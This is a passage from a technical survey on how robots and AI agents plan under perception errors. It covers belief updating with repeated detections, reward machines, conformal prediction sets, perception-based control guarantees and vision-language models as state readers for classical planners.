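| Count top labels | 34.2 | 89.5 | 22.9 | 53.8 |
| Multiply | 36.1 | 90.8 | 25.8 | 57.9 |
| Multiply, regularised | 39.4 | 91.4 | 25.9 | 58.0 |
| Multiply, weighted | 38.8 | 91.8 | 30.1 | 63.7 |
| Both changes | 42.0 | 92.2 | 30.0 | 63.9 |

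Weighting helped most on the real scenes, perhaps because more of their images were unlike the training data. The gains were uneven, and the IoU for televisions in ScanNet fell from 31.9 with plain multiplication to 12.6 with both changes.

Averaging gave the least accurate maps here, although it did well on calibration in the other study. Both results can hold because another rule can pick the right class more often than averaging and still be too confident when it is wrong. Morilla-Cabello and colleagues measured only accuracy and overlap. Their weights also do not directly account for repeated mistakes. If the network makes the same mistake in 50 images and its predictions hardly vary, all 50 keep nearly their full weight.

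### Repeated detections in tasks with several stages

Repetition causes a different error when an agent has to remember whether an event has happened. A reward machine describes a task as a finite-state machine whose state records the agent's progress. Events such as "picked up the package" move the machine from one state to another and produce rewards. Unless its event detectors are perfect, the agent can't always know the machine's state, so it needs a belief about that state.

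*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) and *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) study a mining robot that must dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The reward machine has one state for "no gold yet" and one for "has gold". The robot knows its position but cannot tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. For each cell, it has only a probability that digging there yields gold.

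Thresholding treats an event as real if its probability is at least 50%. In one version of the task, a nearby cell held pyrite, but the robot gave it a 60% chance of holding gold. With thresholding, the robot often dug there and went straight to the depot, which earned nothing.

Independent belief updating keeps a probability for each state of the machine. At each step, the new probability of state u is

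b′(u) = Σ P(σ) b(u′),

where the sum runs over every earlier state u′ and every set of events σ that together lead to u. The formula treats each detection as a separate chance for the event to occur. After k digs in a cell with a 30% chance of gold, the robot's belief that it has gold is 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 51% after two digs and 97% after ten. The true probability stays at 30%, because either every dig in that cell yields gold or none does. Robots trained with this update dug in the same cell again and again.

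Even the best possible detector at every step does not solve the problem. In another task, a household robot must make sure that three chores are done before it leaves. Each is already done with probability 1/3, and the robot cannot see the kitchen from the foyer, so the best estimate for each chore stays at 1/3 while the robot is there. If the robot treats the estimates from each step as independent, its belief that a chore is done rises to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps, or 98% after ten. The trained robot often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the kitchen was clean increased.

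In the mine, the agent only needs to count the first dig in each cell. This method was much more robust to errors than independent updating in the 2022 experiments. But it requires a list of cells, and a robot with a camera rarely receives exactly the same image twice. For image-based tasks, Li and colleagues trained a recurrent network, which processes a sequence and keeps a memory of it, to predict the machine's state from the agent's whole history. They trained it on histories labelled with the true machine state, so it could learn which detections repeat each other.

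In 2022, agents with this network did about as well on two image-based tasks as agents that knew the machine's true state. Thresholding and independent updating each failed completely on one of the tasks. In 2024, Li and colleagues tested four tasks, including one in which a simulated robot car had to touch a pillar of a named colour. Agents with the recurrent network again performed nearly as well as agents with perfect detectors, and the network predicted the machine's state more accurately than the other methods on every task. A general-purpose agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, each network works for only one task, and its predictions may be poor for events that are rare in its training data.

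Independent updating is still in use. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) introduces Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine from noisy detections and then tracks the machine's state with the same formula. In a grid world where an agent fetches coffee and visits rooms in order, Prob-IRM solved all three main tasks when detections were 100% or 90% reliable, but struggled on the hardest task at 80%. A method that ignored the noise did well only with perfect detectors.

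Prob-IRM also beat a correct, hand-written machine when all the detectors were noisy. Each step adds a little false probability that the agent has already fetched and delivered the coffee, and the program ends an episode when the belief that the task is over passes one half. At 0.2% per step, for example, that would happen after 347 steps. The learned machine accumulated this probability more slowly. So an exact task description combined with independent updating can do worse than an inexact one.

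With detections at 80% reliability, performance was high for sequences of up to three locations, began to drop at four and collapsed at five. Parac and colleagues attribute the decline to a shortage of error-free examples. If each visit has an 80% chance of a correct detection, 51% of three-location sequences are free of errors, compared with 33% of five-location sequences.

### Choosing where to look from

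The agent's route also determines which errors it encounters. In a driving task from studies of reward machines, an agent must pass a traffic light, collect a package and return. Its camera faces forwards, so it cannot see the light when it reverses through the junction. If the light is green more often than red, thresholding labels an unseen light as green. The agent learned to drive backwards through red lights because its detector never registered the violation.

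A planner that assumes independent errors is also biased toward staying in one place, because it values a second image from the same spot as highly as one from a new spot, and staying usually carries a smaller penalty. Suppose the crossing robot has seen one "clear" label, and a shadow would make any further label from that spot a copy. As before, going now is worth 7.03 and another look from the same spot is worth 6.03. If the robot moves to a place where the shadow does not matter and gets a new label with 90% accuracy, it can go after a second "clear" and detour after a "blocked". This plan is worth 8.49 minus the penalty for the move and the look, so the robot should move if that penalty is below 1.46.

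The classifier must also be accurate enough from the new viewpoint to change the decision. If it is right only 70% of the time from there, a "blocked" label raises the probability of a blockage from 2.7% to 6.1%. That is still below the 9.1% at which the robot should detour, so the robot would go ahead whatever the label was, and moving to the new viewpoint would not help. Under these payoffs the accuracy has to exceed 78%.

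To make this comparison, the robot needs a model of how the classifier's accuracy depends on the viewpoint. The learned fusion rule of Correia Marques and colleagues contains a simple model of this kind, a table of weights for each combination of predicted class, distance and viewing angle. Morilla-Cabello and colleagues cite two earlier works by Vadim Indelman and co-authors that use the network's uncertainty when combining observations. The 2018 work with Feldman classifies objects with a viewpoint-dependent model, and the 2023 work with Tchuiev extends the approach to planning. Morilla-Cabello and colleagues propose moving the camera towards informative viewpoints as the next step for their own maps.

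*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty* (Wu and Yu, 2025) tests a version of active viewing on a simulated robot arm that stacks household objects. A network estimates the probability of relations such as "A is on B". If a relation that matters for the plan has a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, the robot moves its camera closer or pushes an obstacle aside, then takes a new image. The robot succeeded in 88% of 50 trials with these actions and 78% without them, a difference of five trials. The version without them took no extra images, so the test does not separate the benefit of a new viewpoint from the benefit of a second image.

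### A guaranteed number of looks

Wu and Yu also prove a theorem about how many looks such a robot needs. Let U be its uncertainty, and suppose every look removes the same share α of it, so that after k looks

Uₖ = U₀ (1 − α)ᵏ.

The robot stops when U falls below 1 − τ + ε, where τ is the confidence it requires and ε is the classifier's calibration error. Solving for k gives the number of looks:

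k* = ⌈ log((1 − τ + ε) / U₀) / log(1 − α) ⌉.

The brackets mean rounding up. A larger ε raises the level at which the robot may stop, so under this formula worse calibration requires fewer looks. Wu and Yu say that worse calibration requires more looks, and present this as a link between calibration and planning. With their values of τ = 0.7, α = 0.3 and U₀ = 0.5, the formula gives one look for their ε of 0.073 and none for ε = 0.2. They report two looks, which is the result for ε = 0.

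The constant share α matters more because the theorem assumes it rather than deriving it. Wu and Yu estimated an average α of 0.287 from 20 episodes, falling slightly from 0.30 at the first look to 0.28 at the third. However, they calculated the uncertainty from the network's own probabilities, which can become more certain without becoming more accurate.

Such a measurement would support the theorem almost perfectly at a crossing where every label copies the first. The robot calculates a 2.7% chance of a blockage after one "clear" label, 0.31% after two and 0.03% after three, so each look seems to remove between 86% and 89% of the uncertainty. But the true chance stays at 2.7%, so the second and third looks remove nothing. Even with fresh labels, the share removed is constant only as a rough average. For example, a first "blocked" label raises the chance that the robot's best guess is wrong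 from 20% to 31%.

A more realistic formula would include a part F that further looks cannot remove:

Uₖ = F + (U₀ − F)(1 − α)ᵏ.

If F is above the level at which the robot may stop looking, no number of looks is enough. Wu and Yu's program avoids an endless search by allowing only three attempts, and its required confidence of 0.7 is easy to reach. The crossing robot has a stricter requirement: with fresh labels, it should go only once the chance of a blockage is below about 1.4%. Starting from 20% with α = 0.287, the theorem gives eight looks. At the shadowed crossing, F is 2.7% after a "clear" label, so a robot that updated correctly but kept waiting for 1.4% would never move, even though going at once is worth 7.03.

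## Planning against sets of possible states

The crossing robot's belief was wrong at the shadowed crossing because the planner multiplied probabilities for labels that were copies of each other. Some designers avoid this by having the perception system output a prediction set instead of probabilities. This is a set of labels built to contain the true label with a chosen probability, called the coverage. The planner then looks for a plan that is acceptable for every label in the set. The crossing robot goes if the set is {clear} and detours if it is {blocked} or {clear, blocked}.

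A plan that is acceptable for every state in the set is acceptable for the true state whenever the set contains it. If the set contains the true state in 95% of cases, the plan is therefore acceptable in at least 95% of cases. The share is often higher, because a plan can happen to work even when the set misses the true state. The planner treats all states in the set alike, however likely they are. The threshold rule of Schäfers and colleagues for doubtful images is milder, because it keeps the current belief and only ignores the image.

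### Building the set

The usual method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed over several decades. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), it needs no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses labelled images that the classifier did not train on:

1. **Score.** Choose a number that is high when a label fits the classifier's output badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gives the label.
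2. **Calibration data.** Compute the score of the true label for each of n labelled images.
3. **Quantile.** Choose the share of misses to tolerate, α. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ as the threshold q. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
4. **Prediction set.** For a new image, include every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose the classifier with the labels "clear", "pedestrian" and "parked van" has these true-label scores on ten calibration images: 0.03, 0.05, 0.07, 0.10, 0.12, 0.19, 0.26, 0.38, 0.55 and 0.80. For a new image, it outputs 0.70 for "clear", 0.25 for "pedestrian" and 0.05 for "parked van".

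| Coverage required | Position k | Threshold q | Lowest probability included | Set for the new image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Clear |
| 90% | 10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | Clear, pedestrian |
| 95% | 11 | Infinite | 0 | All three |

The robot goes at 80% and detours at 90% and 95%. A set can also be empty, as when an image's outputs are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and no label reaches 0.45. The designer needs a rule for such cases, such as using the top label.

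The proof of coverage compares the new image's true-label score with the ten calibration scores. It assumes that the eleven cases are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally probable, as with independent draws from one population. If there are no ties, the new score is equally likely to have any of the eleven ranks. It is at most the ninth-smallest calibration score exactly when its rank is nine or lower, which has probability 9/11, or about 82%. In general, the probability is k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α, and ties can only raise it. The proof does not depend on the classifier's accuracy, so a poor classifier gives larger sets with the same coverage.

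The 82% is an average over calibration samples as well as new images. If many engineers each collected ten calibration images, about one in ten would get true coverage below 66%. An engineer can allow for this by setting a stricter threshold. With 400 calibration cases, a threshold set for about 89% coverage gives 99% certainty that the true coverage is at least 85%.

Coverage also averages over easy and hard cases. In the earlier example, where half of the robot's images are foggy, the top label alone has 90% coverage overall, but 99% on sharp images and 81% on foggy ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) cites proofs that no method can guarantee coverage for each individual input if the inputs may follow any continuous distribution.

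### Coverage is not value

The table compares the sets that the crossing robot can get from its original classifier, which gives every label the same confidence.

| Rule | Coverage | Average looks | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One look, 90% coverage required | 90% | 1 | 4.20 |
| One look, 99% coverage required | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Look until one label leads by three | 99.9% | 3.74 | 4.22 |
| Look until one label leads by two | 98.8% | 2.44 | 5.22 |

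If the set must contain the true label with 90% probability, the top label alone is enough. At 99%, the set from a single look must contain both labels, whatever the image shows. The robot would then detour every time, so it does better not to look, which gives a value of 0. With more looks it can reach 99% with a single label, but the best policy stops looking at 98.8%, and requiring 99% lowers the value by 1.00 per crossing.

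The 99% requirement is less damaging if the classifier's confidence varies. The 99% set contains one label for a sharp image and both labels for a foggy one. A robot that looks once and goes only if the image is sharp and classified as "clear" gets 2.86.

Coverage also doesn't measure which states the sets miss. The three classifiers compared earlier all reach 90% coverage with their top label, but their values range from −3.0 to 5.64. A designer can calibrate separately for each true state, using only images of blocked crossings to set the threshold for "blocked". The same proof then guarantees coverage for blocked crossings, but a finite threshold for 99% coverage requires at least 99 such images.

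Sets of positions pose the same trade-off between safety and efficiency. In *Learnable Conformal Prediction with Context-Aware Nonconformity Functions for Robotic Planning and Perception*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2025) planned routes through five simulated environments where the laser scanner missed glass, some obstacles were partly hidden and the robot's estimated position drifted. Standard conformal prediction adds the same safety margin around every obstacle. Their method trains a small network to use features such as passage width to choose a margin for each point on the route, then calibrates the result.

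Over 1,250 trials per method, the robot with learned margins succeeded in 91.5% of trials, and its routes were 4.5% longer than those of a planner that ignores perception errors. With the fixed margin, it succeeded in 87.8% of trials, and its routes were 12.2% longer. The robot with learned margins spent more of the route close to obstacles (2.9%, compared with 1.8%) but kept its distance at doorways and corners. The calibration treats each point on a route as a separate case, so its coverage guarantee does not extend to the whole route.

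### How the closed loop breaks exchangeability

Suppose an engineer calibrates the sets on images from runs in which the robot followed its top label, then lets the robot plan with the sets. The robot detours more often, passes obstacles at a greater distance and records images from places it had never visited, so the new images are not exchangeable with the calibration images. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift.

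Even without the shift, coverage for single images would not be enough. If each set contains the truth 90% of the time and misses are independent, all 20 sets in a run of 20 images contain it only about 12% of the time. Misses within a run are rarely independent, because each image depends on earlier actions.

### One score for each run

A designer can treat a whole run as one calibration case. The run's score is the highest score that the correct action receives at any step. If the threshold is above the run's score, every set in the run contains the correct action, so the usual coverage proof applies to the whole run. This holds even if the steps depend on one another and the runs differ in length.

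*ENCP* (Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra, 2026) tests this on agents that follow written directions through photographed buildings. At each step, the set contains possible moves instead of labels. Before applying the threshold, the method divides each move's score by 2 minus the agent's highest probability for any move, which admits more moves when the agent is unsure. With a threshold of 0.4, a move can enter the set with an original score of up to 0.44 if the top move's probability is 0.9, and up to 0.68 if that probability is 0.3.

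The table compares this method with ordinary calibration on steps pooled from all runs, for one of the four agents. Coverage here is the average share of steps where the set contained the correct move.

| Coverage required | Pooled steps: coverage | Pooled steps: moves per set | One score per run: coverage | One score per run: moves per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85.4% | 2.6 | 96.5% | 6.7 |
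| 80% | 72.9% | 1.4 | 93.6% | 6.1 |
| 70% | 60.8% | 1.0 | 89.7% | 5.2 |

Pooling fell short of the requirement at every level because easy steps outnumber hard ones and lower the threshold. At 70%, its sets contained only the agent's top move, so it was equivalent to top-label planning. The new method exceeded the requirement with much larger sets, because a single hard step determines the score for the whole run.

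These figures come from buildings that the agents had not seen in training, while the calibration runs came from familiar buildings. When Feliren and colleagues split one pool of runs at random, coverage of whole runs was within 0.2 percentage points of the required level. In the unfamiliar buildings, coverage fell below that level in five of the six combinations of agent and dataset. Treating each run as one case removes the dependence between steps, but not the difference between familiar and unfamiliar buildings.

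In *CPNAV*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied the same principle to a robot that searches unfamiliar homes for an object. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, scores each possible move. They rated each route by its lowest-scoring move, so a route with scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7 was rated 0.4. For each of 500 calibration runs, they looked for the highest-rated route to the object. During a search, the robot discards every move that scores below the calibrated threshold. If no moves are left, it turns back and tries another branch.

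Compared with following the model's highest score, this method raised the success rate by 6.2% and 12.4%, in relative terms, on two collections of simulated homes. On a real robot the relative gain was 24.9%, but over only 24 episodes. In simulation, the method guarantees a 70% chance that the robot does not discard the good route, which is weaker than a 70% chance that it finds the object.

### Calibrating for every route

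A score computed for each run still depends on how the agent behaved during calibration. A designer can remove this dependence by taking the worst error over every route the agent could follow. Each calibration case is then a whole environment, and its score stays the same if the planner changes.

*Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a vehicle that must stay 4 metres from a person, 2 from a truck, 1 from a car and half a metre from a tree. The vehicle builds a map that gives each cell a probability for every class. The score of a calibration environment is the largest value of 1 minus the probability of a cell's true class, over all cells, times and routes. In a new environment, each cell gets a prediction set, and the planner keeps the largest distance that any label in the set requires.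 If a cell's set is {tree, person}, the vehicle stays 4 metres away. If no route satisfies all the distances, the vehicle explores until the sets shrink.

The study calibrated on 50 simulated environments and tested on 61 others. It compared its planner with one that used the top label and one that built sets directly from the map's uncalibrated probabilities.

| Planner | Coverage required | All cells' sets correct | Missions completed | Average route |
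|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top label | None | 10.2% | 65.6% | 48.9 m |
| Uncalibrated sets | 90% | 41.7% | 76.7% | 66.1 m |
| Calibrated sets | 85% | 86.9% | 95.1% | 69.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 90% | 90.2% | 96.7% | 71.7 m |
| Calibrated sets | 95% | 93.4% | 98.4% | 74.7 m |

Most failures of the two other planners involved partly hidden objects. When trees hid part of a person, the map often gave "tree" the highest probability in that cell, and the top-label planner came too close to the person before the label changed. The calibrated set for the cell contained "tree", "person" and "free space".

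Compared with uncalibrated sets, calibrated sets increased mission success far more than they lengthened the routes. The required coverage made little difference, with one more success out of 61 at each step from 85% to 90% to 95%. Missions succeeded more often than the maps were correct because many wrong cells were far from the route.

The theorem requires the worst error over every possible route, which nobody can compute, so Sundarsingh and colleagues sampled ten routes in each environment. It also assumes a sensor that covers all directions. The vehicle's camera had only a 90-degree view, but they saw no failures for this reason. When they changed the lighting from midday to dusk and dawn and placed the trees at random, the share of fully correct maps fell from 90.2% to 80.3%. The vehicle still completed 93.4% of its missions.

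Dixit and colleagues introduced the method of taking the worst case over an environment and applied it to obstacle detection. Their detector draws boxes around obstacles. For each calibration room, they find the smallest distance by which they must enlarge the boxes to enclose all the obstacles from every sampled position. The threshold is a quantile of these distances over about 400 rooms, with the stricter setting that gives 99% certainty.

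If the enlarged boxes from every position contain the obstacle, their overlap does too, so the robot can keep only the overlap. For example, if one view places the edge of a chair between 3.0 and 4.0 metres away and another between 3.5 and 4.6, the edge lies between 3.5 and 4.0. The overlap shrinks as the robot moves, but the guarantee doesn't weaken, because it covers all positions at once. If it covered only single images, each new image would add another chance of excluding the true position.

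In 100 simulated rooms, the robot had no collisions but reached the goal slightly less often than with other methods. Dixit and colleagues then tested a four-legged robot in 30 real arrangements of chairs, with a required safety rate of 85%. Their method enlarged the boxes by 0.73 metres, while a comparison method that averaged errors over positions, instead of taking the worst, enlarged them by 0.02 metres.

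| Method | Box enlargement | Trials without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Worst position in each room | 0.73 m | 90% |
| Average over positions | 0.02 m | 50% |

The comparison method misclassified part of an obstacle as free space in every trial. Thirty trials are too few to confirm an 85% guarantee, but the difference between the methods is large. The chairs did not move, and the overlap step would fail with moving obstacles.

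### Adjusting the threshold on the way

When conditions keep changing, no fixed calibration set represents them. An agent that soon finds out whether its sets were right can adjust the threshold as it goes. After each step, it changes the threshold by

q(t + 1) = q(t) + η(m(t) − α),

where m(t) is 1 if the last set missed the truth and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With α = 0.1 and η = 0.5 metres, a miss widens the margin by 0.45 metres and a success narrows it by 0.05. The margin therefore stays level only when one set in ten misses. Adding up the changes over T steps gives

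average of m = α + [q(T + 1) − q(1)] / (ηT).

If the threshold stays within a fixed range, the last term goes to zero and the long-run share of misses approaches α. The argument does not assume exchangeability.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) extends this rule for a robot that walks through crowds. The robot predicts where each pedestrian will be at several future moments and keeps a separate threshold for each moment. The rule also adds a term that grows with the accumulated misses, so the threshold reacts more strongly after a run of bad predictions. The score is the square root of the sum of the squared errors for all tracked pedestrians, so errors of 0.3 and 0.4 metres for two people give a score of 0.5.

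Large margins can leave a planner with no route. CoCoNav's planner therefore treats the margins as penalties when it searches for a route, then as strict limits when it checks the result. If the route fails the check, the robot tries a list of slower or turning movements, and if these fail too, it brakes. The system records every step at which no option passed.

The guarantee limits the share of steps at which the robot comes too close to someone to α, plus the share of steps with an untracked pedestrian or no approved movement, plus a term that shrinks slowly over time. With the rule's saturation constant set to 1, this last term is 0.23 after 1,000 steps and 0.11 after a million. Because the guarantee covers only a long-run average, it does not limit when the misses occur. For α = 0.1, a rule that gave an infinite margin nine times out of ten and no margin the tenth time would satisfy the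 guarantee.

People may also react to the robot's new caution, which changes the movements it has to predict. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) proposes recalibrating repeatedly. The designer collects runs, recalculates the sets, smooths the change from the previous sets and lets the robot use the new sets, then repeats these steps until the process converges.

### Staying where perception is reliable

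A designer can keep the agent close to places where someone has measured the perception error, instead of calibrating for every place the agent might reach. Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) do this in *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* for systems such as a car that steers by an estimate of its position. Because the estimate's error is continuous, they use a bound on its size instead of a prediction set. They assume the rules of motion are known and linear.

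1. Near a training state, the error is at most R₀ + S × (distance from that state). R₀ is the largest error on the training data, and S is the fastest rate at which the error grows with distance. The assumption holds only up to a distance r.
2. The system's distance from the training states is at most D + Φe. D is the distance it would reach with perfect perception, e is the largest perception error, and Φ is the factor by which the controller turns perception errors into deviations.
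3. Each bound depends on the other. Substituting the second into the first gives e ≤ (R₀ + SD) / (1 − SΦ).

Suppose R₀ is 0.1 metres, S is 0.2, D is 0.5 metres, Φ is 2 and r is 2 metres. The error is then at most 0.2/0.6 = 0.33 metres, and the car stays within 0.5 + 2 × 0.33 = 1.17 metres of the training states, inside the 2-metre limit. With a more reactive controller, for which Φ is 4, the error bound rises to 1 metre and the distance bound to 4.5 metres. The assumption no longer applies at that distance, so the guarantee is lost. In this example, the guarantee requires Φ to be at most 3.

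To estimate S, Dean and colleagues sample many states around each training state, take the steepest growth in error they observe and add a margin. They tested the method in a driving simulator with two perception systems, one of them a neural network trained on about 30,000 images. In 200 runs, their controllers kept the car near the training data. Standard controllers, designed without the limit on Φ, let the car drift away from the training data until perception failed.

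Their method plans for the worst error within the bound, which makes it cautious. They prove that this caution is unavoidable for some systems. In those systems, if the controller's Φ reaches 1/S, some error pattern within the assumed limits keeps the car from settling on its target.

In *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception*, Sun, Musavi and colleagues (2022) collect pairs of true and perceived states and fit a Gaussian process to them. This statistical model gives a mean and a spread for the error at each perceived state, which they use to build an ellipsoid meant to contain the true state with probability 0.95. A neural network then learns to choose actions that are safe for every state in the ellipsoid. The method does not assume linear motion or smooth errors.

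Safety here depends on a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. The controller must never let h fall faster than a rate proportional to h, so the system approaches the edge more slowly as it gets closer. For example, if h is a car's distance from the edge of its lane and may fall by at most 10% of its value per second, a car 1 metre from the edge may drift outwards at up to 0.1 metres per second. If the set of possible positions reaches to within 0.3 metres of the edge, the limit is 0.03 metres per second.

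When an ellipsoid is so large that no action is safe for every state in it, Sun and colleagues collect more data in that area. They tested the method on a simple vehicle model, a cart that balances a pole, and lane-keeping in a driving simulator, starting each run where the system would become unsafe within a second without control. Controllers that treated the perceived state as exact left the safe region in 58%, 85% and 61% of the runs, respectively. The controllers trained with ellipsoids were much safer, and the targeted data collection needed fewer samples than uniform sampling.

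The method's theorem assumes that every ellipsoid contains the true state, but each ellipsoid is built to do so with 95% probability at a single moment. Over 100 independent moments, all the ellipsoids would contain the true state in only 0.6% of runs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not yet extend to whole trajectories.

The two methods also make different assumptions about unseen states. Dean and colleagues' method assumes that errors grow gradually near the training data, and it keeps the system out of states farther away. Sun and colleagues' method relies on a statistical model to describe errors between the sampled states. Both fail if the perception system starts to behave differently, for example because of snow on the road.

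### Asking for help

An agent can also hand the decision to someone else when a set has several members. Feliren and colleagues simulated this with one of their agents. If a set held more than a certain number of moves, the simulator supplied the correct move.

| The agent asks if the set has more than | How often it asks | Routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| (never asks) | 0% | 71.2% |
| 15 moves | 6.4% | 76.9% |
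| 8 moves | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| 1 move | 68.7% | 98.8% |

The helper in this test knew the whole building and never made a mistake, so the success rates are upper estimates for a human helper. Feliren and colleagues also compared the limits on the test runs rather than choosing one in advance. The help also changes the agent's route, so the coverage guarantee does not apply to the assisted runs.

The helper can be a slower computation. In Wu, Wen and colleagues' (2026) *CovNav*, a robot looking for a bed, for example, asks a small language model whether a bed is likely to be near a sofa it has just seen. If the prediction set contains only "yes" or only "no", the robot uses that answer. If it contains both, the same model reasons step by step before answering, which happened for 12.4% of queries. On two versions of a benchmark, the robot found its target 0.8 and 1.7 percentage points more often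 than the best earlier method. Reasoning about only the uncertain queries kept most of the gain from reasoning about every query, with far less delay.

The size of a set is a rough guide to when help is worthwhile, because it doesn't reflect the penalty for asking. Suppose the crossing robot can ask a person who always knows whether the crossing is clear, at a penalty of c. Asking at the start is worth 8 − c, and the best policy without help is worth 5.22, so the robot should ask at once if c is below 2.78. If c is higher, it should never ask, because each look makes the answer less useful. A rule that uses only the size of the set after one look would never ask at 90% coverage and always ask at 99%, whatever the value of c.

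### Sets compared with beliefs

Planning with sets is more conservative because a set does not distinguish a remote possibility from a likely one. If the robot's set holds both labels, it detours whether the chance of a blockage is 1% or 70%, although going at once is worth 8.9 when the chance is 1%. Planning with sets can also take too much risk. A set with 80% or 90% coverage may leave out an unlikely state with a very large penalty, which a belief would weigh by its probability. For a single decision, a designer can fix both problems by including "blocked" whenever its calibrated probability is at least 9.1%, the robot's break-even point. The payoffs then determine the threshold, and the designer does not choose the coverage directly.

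A belief-based planner gets the highest expected reward if its observation model is right, including how errors repeat from one image to the next. Conformal prediction on whole runs needs no such model, but its calibration runs must be representative. At crossings where every label copies the first, the calibration runs would include the repeated mistakes, and the set would have to contain both labels to meet a 99% requirement. Strict requirements also need many calibration runs. A tolerated failure rate of one in 1,000 takes at least 999.

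Planning with sets takes much less computation at run time than planning with beliefs. Exact planning with beliefs becomes intractable as tasks grow, whereas Sundarsingh and colleagues gave the most demanding label in each cell to a standard route-finding algorithm. Most of the work is done during calibration, when someone has to supply the true labels for dozens or hundreds of environments and compute the worst error in each. The agent also cannot tell from a set how useful another image would be. Sundarsingh and colleagues' vehicle explored by moving towards a randomly chosen cell with more than one possible label, while a belief-based planner can compare the value of looking from different places.

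## Vision-language models that read the state for a planner

The perception systems in the earlier sections mostly choose from a fixed list of labels, and each one needs labelled images for training. A vision-language model (VLM) can answer a new question about an image without new training. Its answer to a question such as "Is the cabinet open?" can serve as one fact in the perceived state.

A classical planner is a program that takes a list of such facts that are true, a goal and a description of each action, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. An action's preconditions are the facts that must hold before it, and its effects are the facts that it changes. For example, the robot can open a cabinet only if the cabinet is closed and within reach and the robot's hand is empty. Afterwards, the cabinet is open and the robot can reach its contents.

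Merler, Dainese and colleagues (2025), in *ViPlan*, connect the two programs in a loop:

1. **Initial reading.** The VLM answers a yes-or-no question about every possible fact, and the planner makes a plan from the answers.
2. **Precondition check.** Before each action, the VLM answers questions about its preconditions from the current image.
3. **Effect check.** After the action, the VLM answers questions about its effects from a new image.
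4. **Replanning.** If an answer differs from what the action's description requires, the VLM reads the whole state again and the planner makes a new plan.

This is top-label planning with many small labels. The effect check lets the robot detect a failed action. When Merler and colleagues made a tenth of all moves fail at random in a block-stacking task, success rates stayed about the same. They ran every model at a setting meant to remove randomness from the answers, so the first precondition check adds nothing, because it repeats a question the VLM has just answered about the same image.

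For the same reason, one wrong answer can leave the robot stuck. In one run, the VLM answered that an orange block was not at the top of its column when it was, and the planner could find no valid plan. In another, it answered that an open window was closed. The planner chose to open the window, the simulator rejected the action, and the image stayed the same, so the planner can keep trying the same action. Merler and colleagues tried adding the earlier questions and answers to the prompt, with a warning that some might be wrong. Average success stayed at 47% on the block tasks and rose from 4% to 5% on household tasks.

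### The arithmetic of many answers

If a plan depends on 20 answers and each is independently right 95% of the time, the probability that all 20 are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The table extends the calculation.

| Accuracy per answer | All of 20 right | All of 60 right | All of 120 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 98% | 67% | 30% | 9% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% | 30% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% | 89% |

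Some ViPlan tasks need up to 120 correct answers. The calculation is only a rough guide to success because it assumes that every fact matters equally and that any error makes the task fail.

The hardest block tasks have six blocks and four columns, so describing the state takes 84 yes/no facts: 30 for whether one block is on another, 24 for whether a block is in a given column, 24 for whether one column is to the left or right of another, and 6 for whether a block is at the top of its column. At 98% accuracy, a model would get all 84 right 18% of the time if its errors were independent. Yet models with 98% accuracy on these tasks solved between 4% (Qwen3-VL 8B) and 60% (InternVL3.5 38B) of them. GPT-5.2 solved 36%.

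Average accuracy doesn't show which answers are wrong. No move depends on the 24 facts about left and right, but the six facts about top blocks determine which moves are legal. A model that guessed those six at random and got everything else right would average 96% on a full reading but get all six right only once in 64 attempts. Merler and colleagues found that the question about the top block was much harder than the others, and some models did little better than chance on it.

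### Reading the state or planning directly

A VLM can also choose the actions itself, without a planner. Merler and colleagues built their benchmark to compare the two arrangements on the same tasks. It has 75 tasks with photorealistic coloured blocks and 75 in a simulated home, where a robot sorts books, packs food or closes windows. Each set has 25 tasks at each of three difficulty levels. They screened 21 open models, selected the best five, and ran four versions of each arrangement.

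When planning directly, the VLM receives the image, the goal, the available actions and a list of what it has already tried. It writes a full plan or a single action, and the robot carries out one action before querying the VLM again. In the home, many facts are out of sight, so the simulator supplies them as text to the VLM planner and as state entries to the classical planner. The table gives the average share of tasks solved.

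| Tasks | VLM reads the state, classical planner plans | VLM plans directly |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks, simple | 67% | 22% |
| Blocks, medium | 47% | 6% |
| Blocks, hard | 24% | 1% |
| **All block tasks** | **46%** | **9%** |
| Household, simple | 11% | 58% |
| Household, medium | 1% | 27% |
| Household, hard | 3% | 18% |
| **All household tasks** | **5%** | **34%** |

Much of the reversal is due to the accuracy of the answers. Without step-by-step reasoning, the five models answered 93% to 100% of the questions about blocks correctly, but only 46% to 80% of those about the home. At 75% accuracy, 20 independent answers are all correct only 0.3% of the time. Even the best models were less than 90% accurate on whether an object is open, within reach or next to another object. Some of these questions have no clear answer in an image, since "next to" and "within reach" depend on how close counts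 as close enough.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not consistently help. It lowered the success rate of direct planning with full plans from 39% to 23% on the household tasks.

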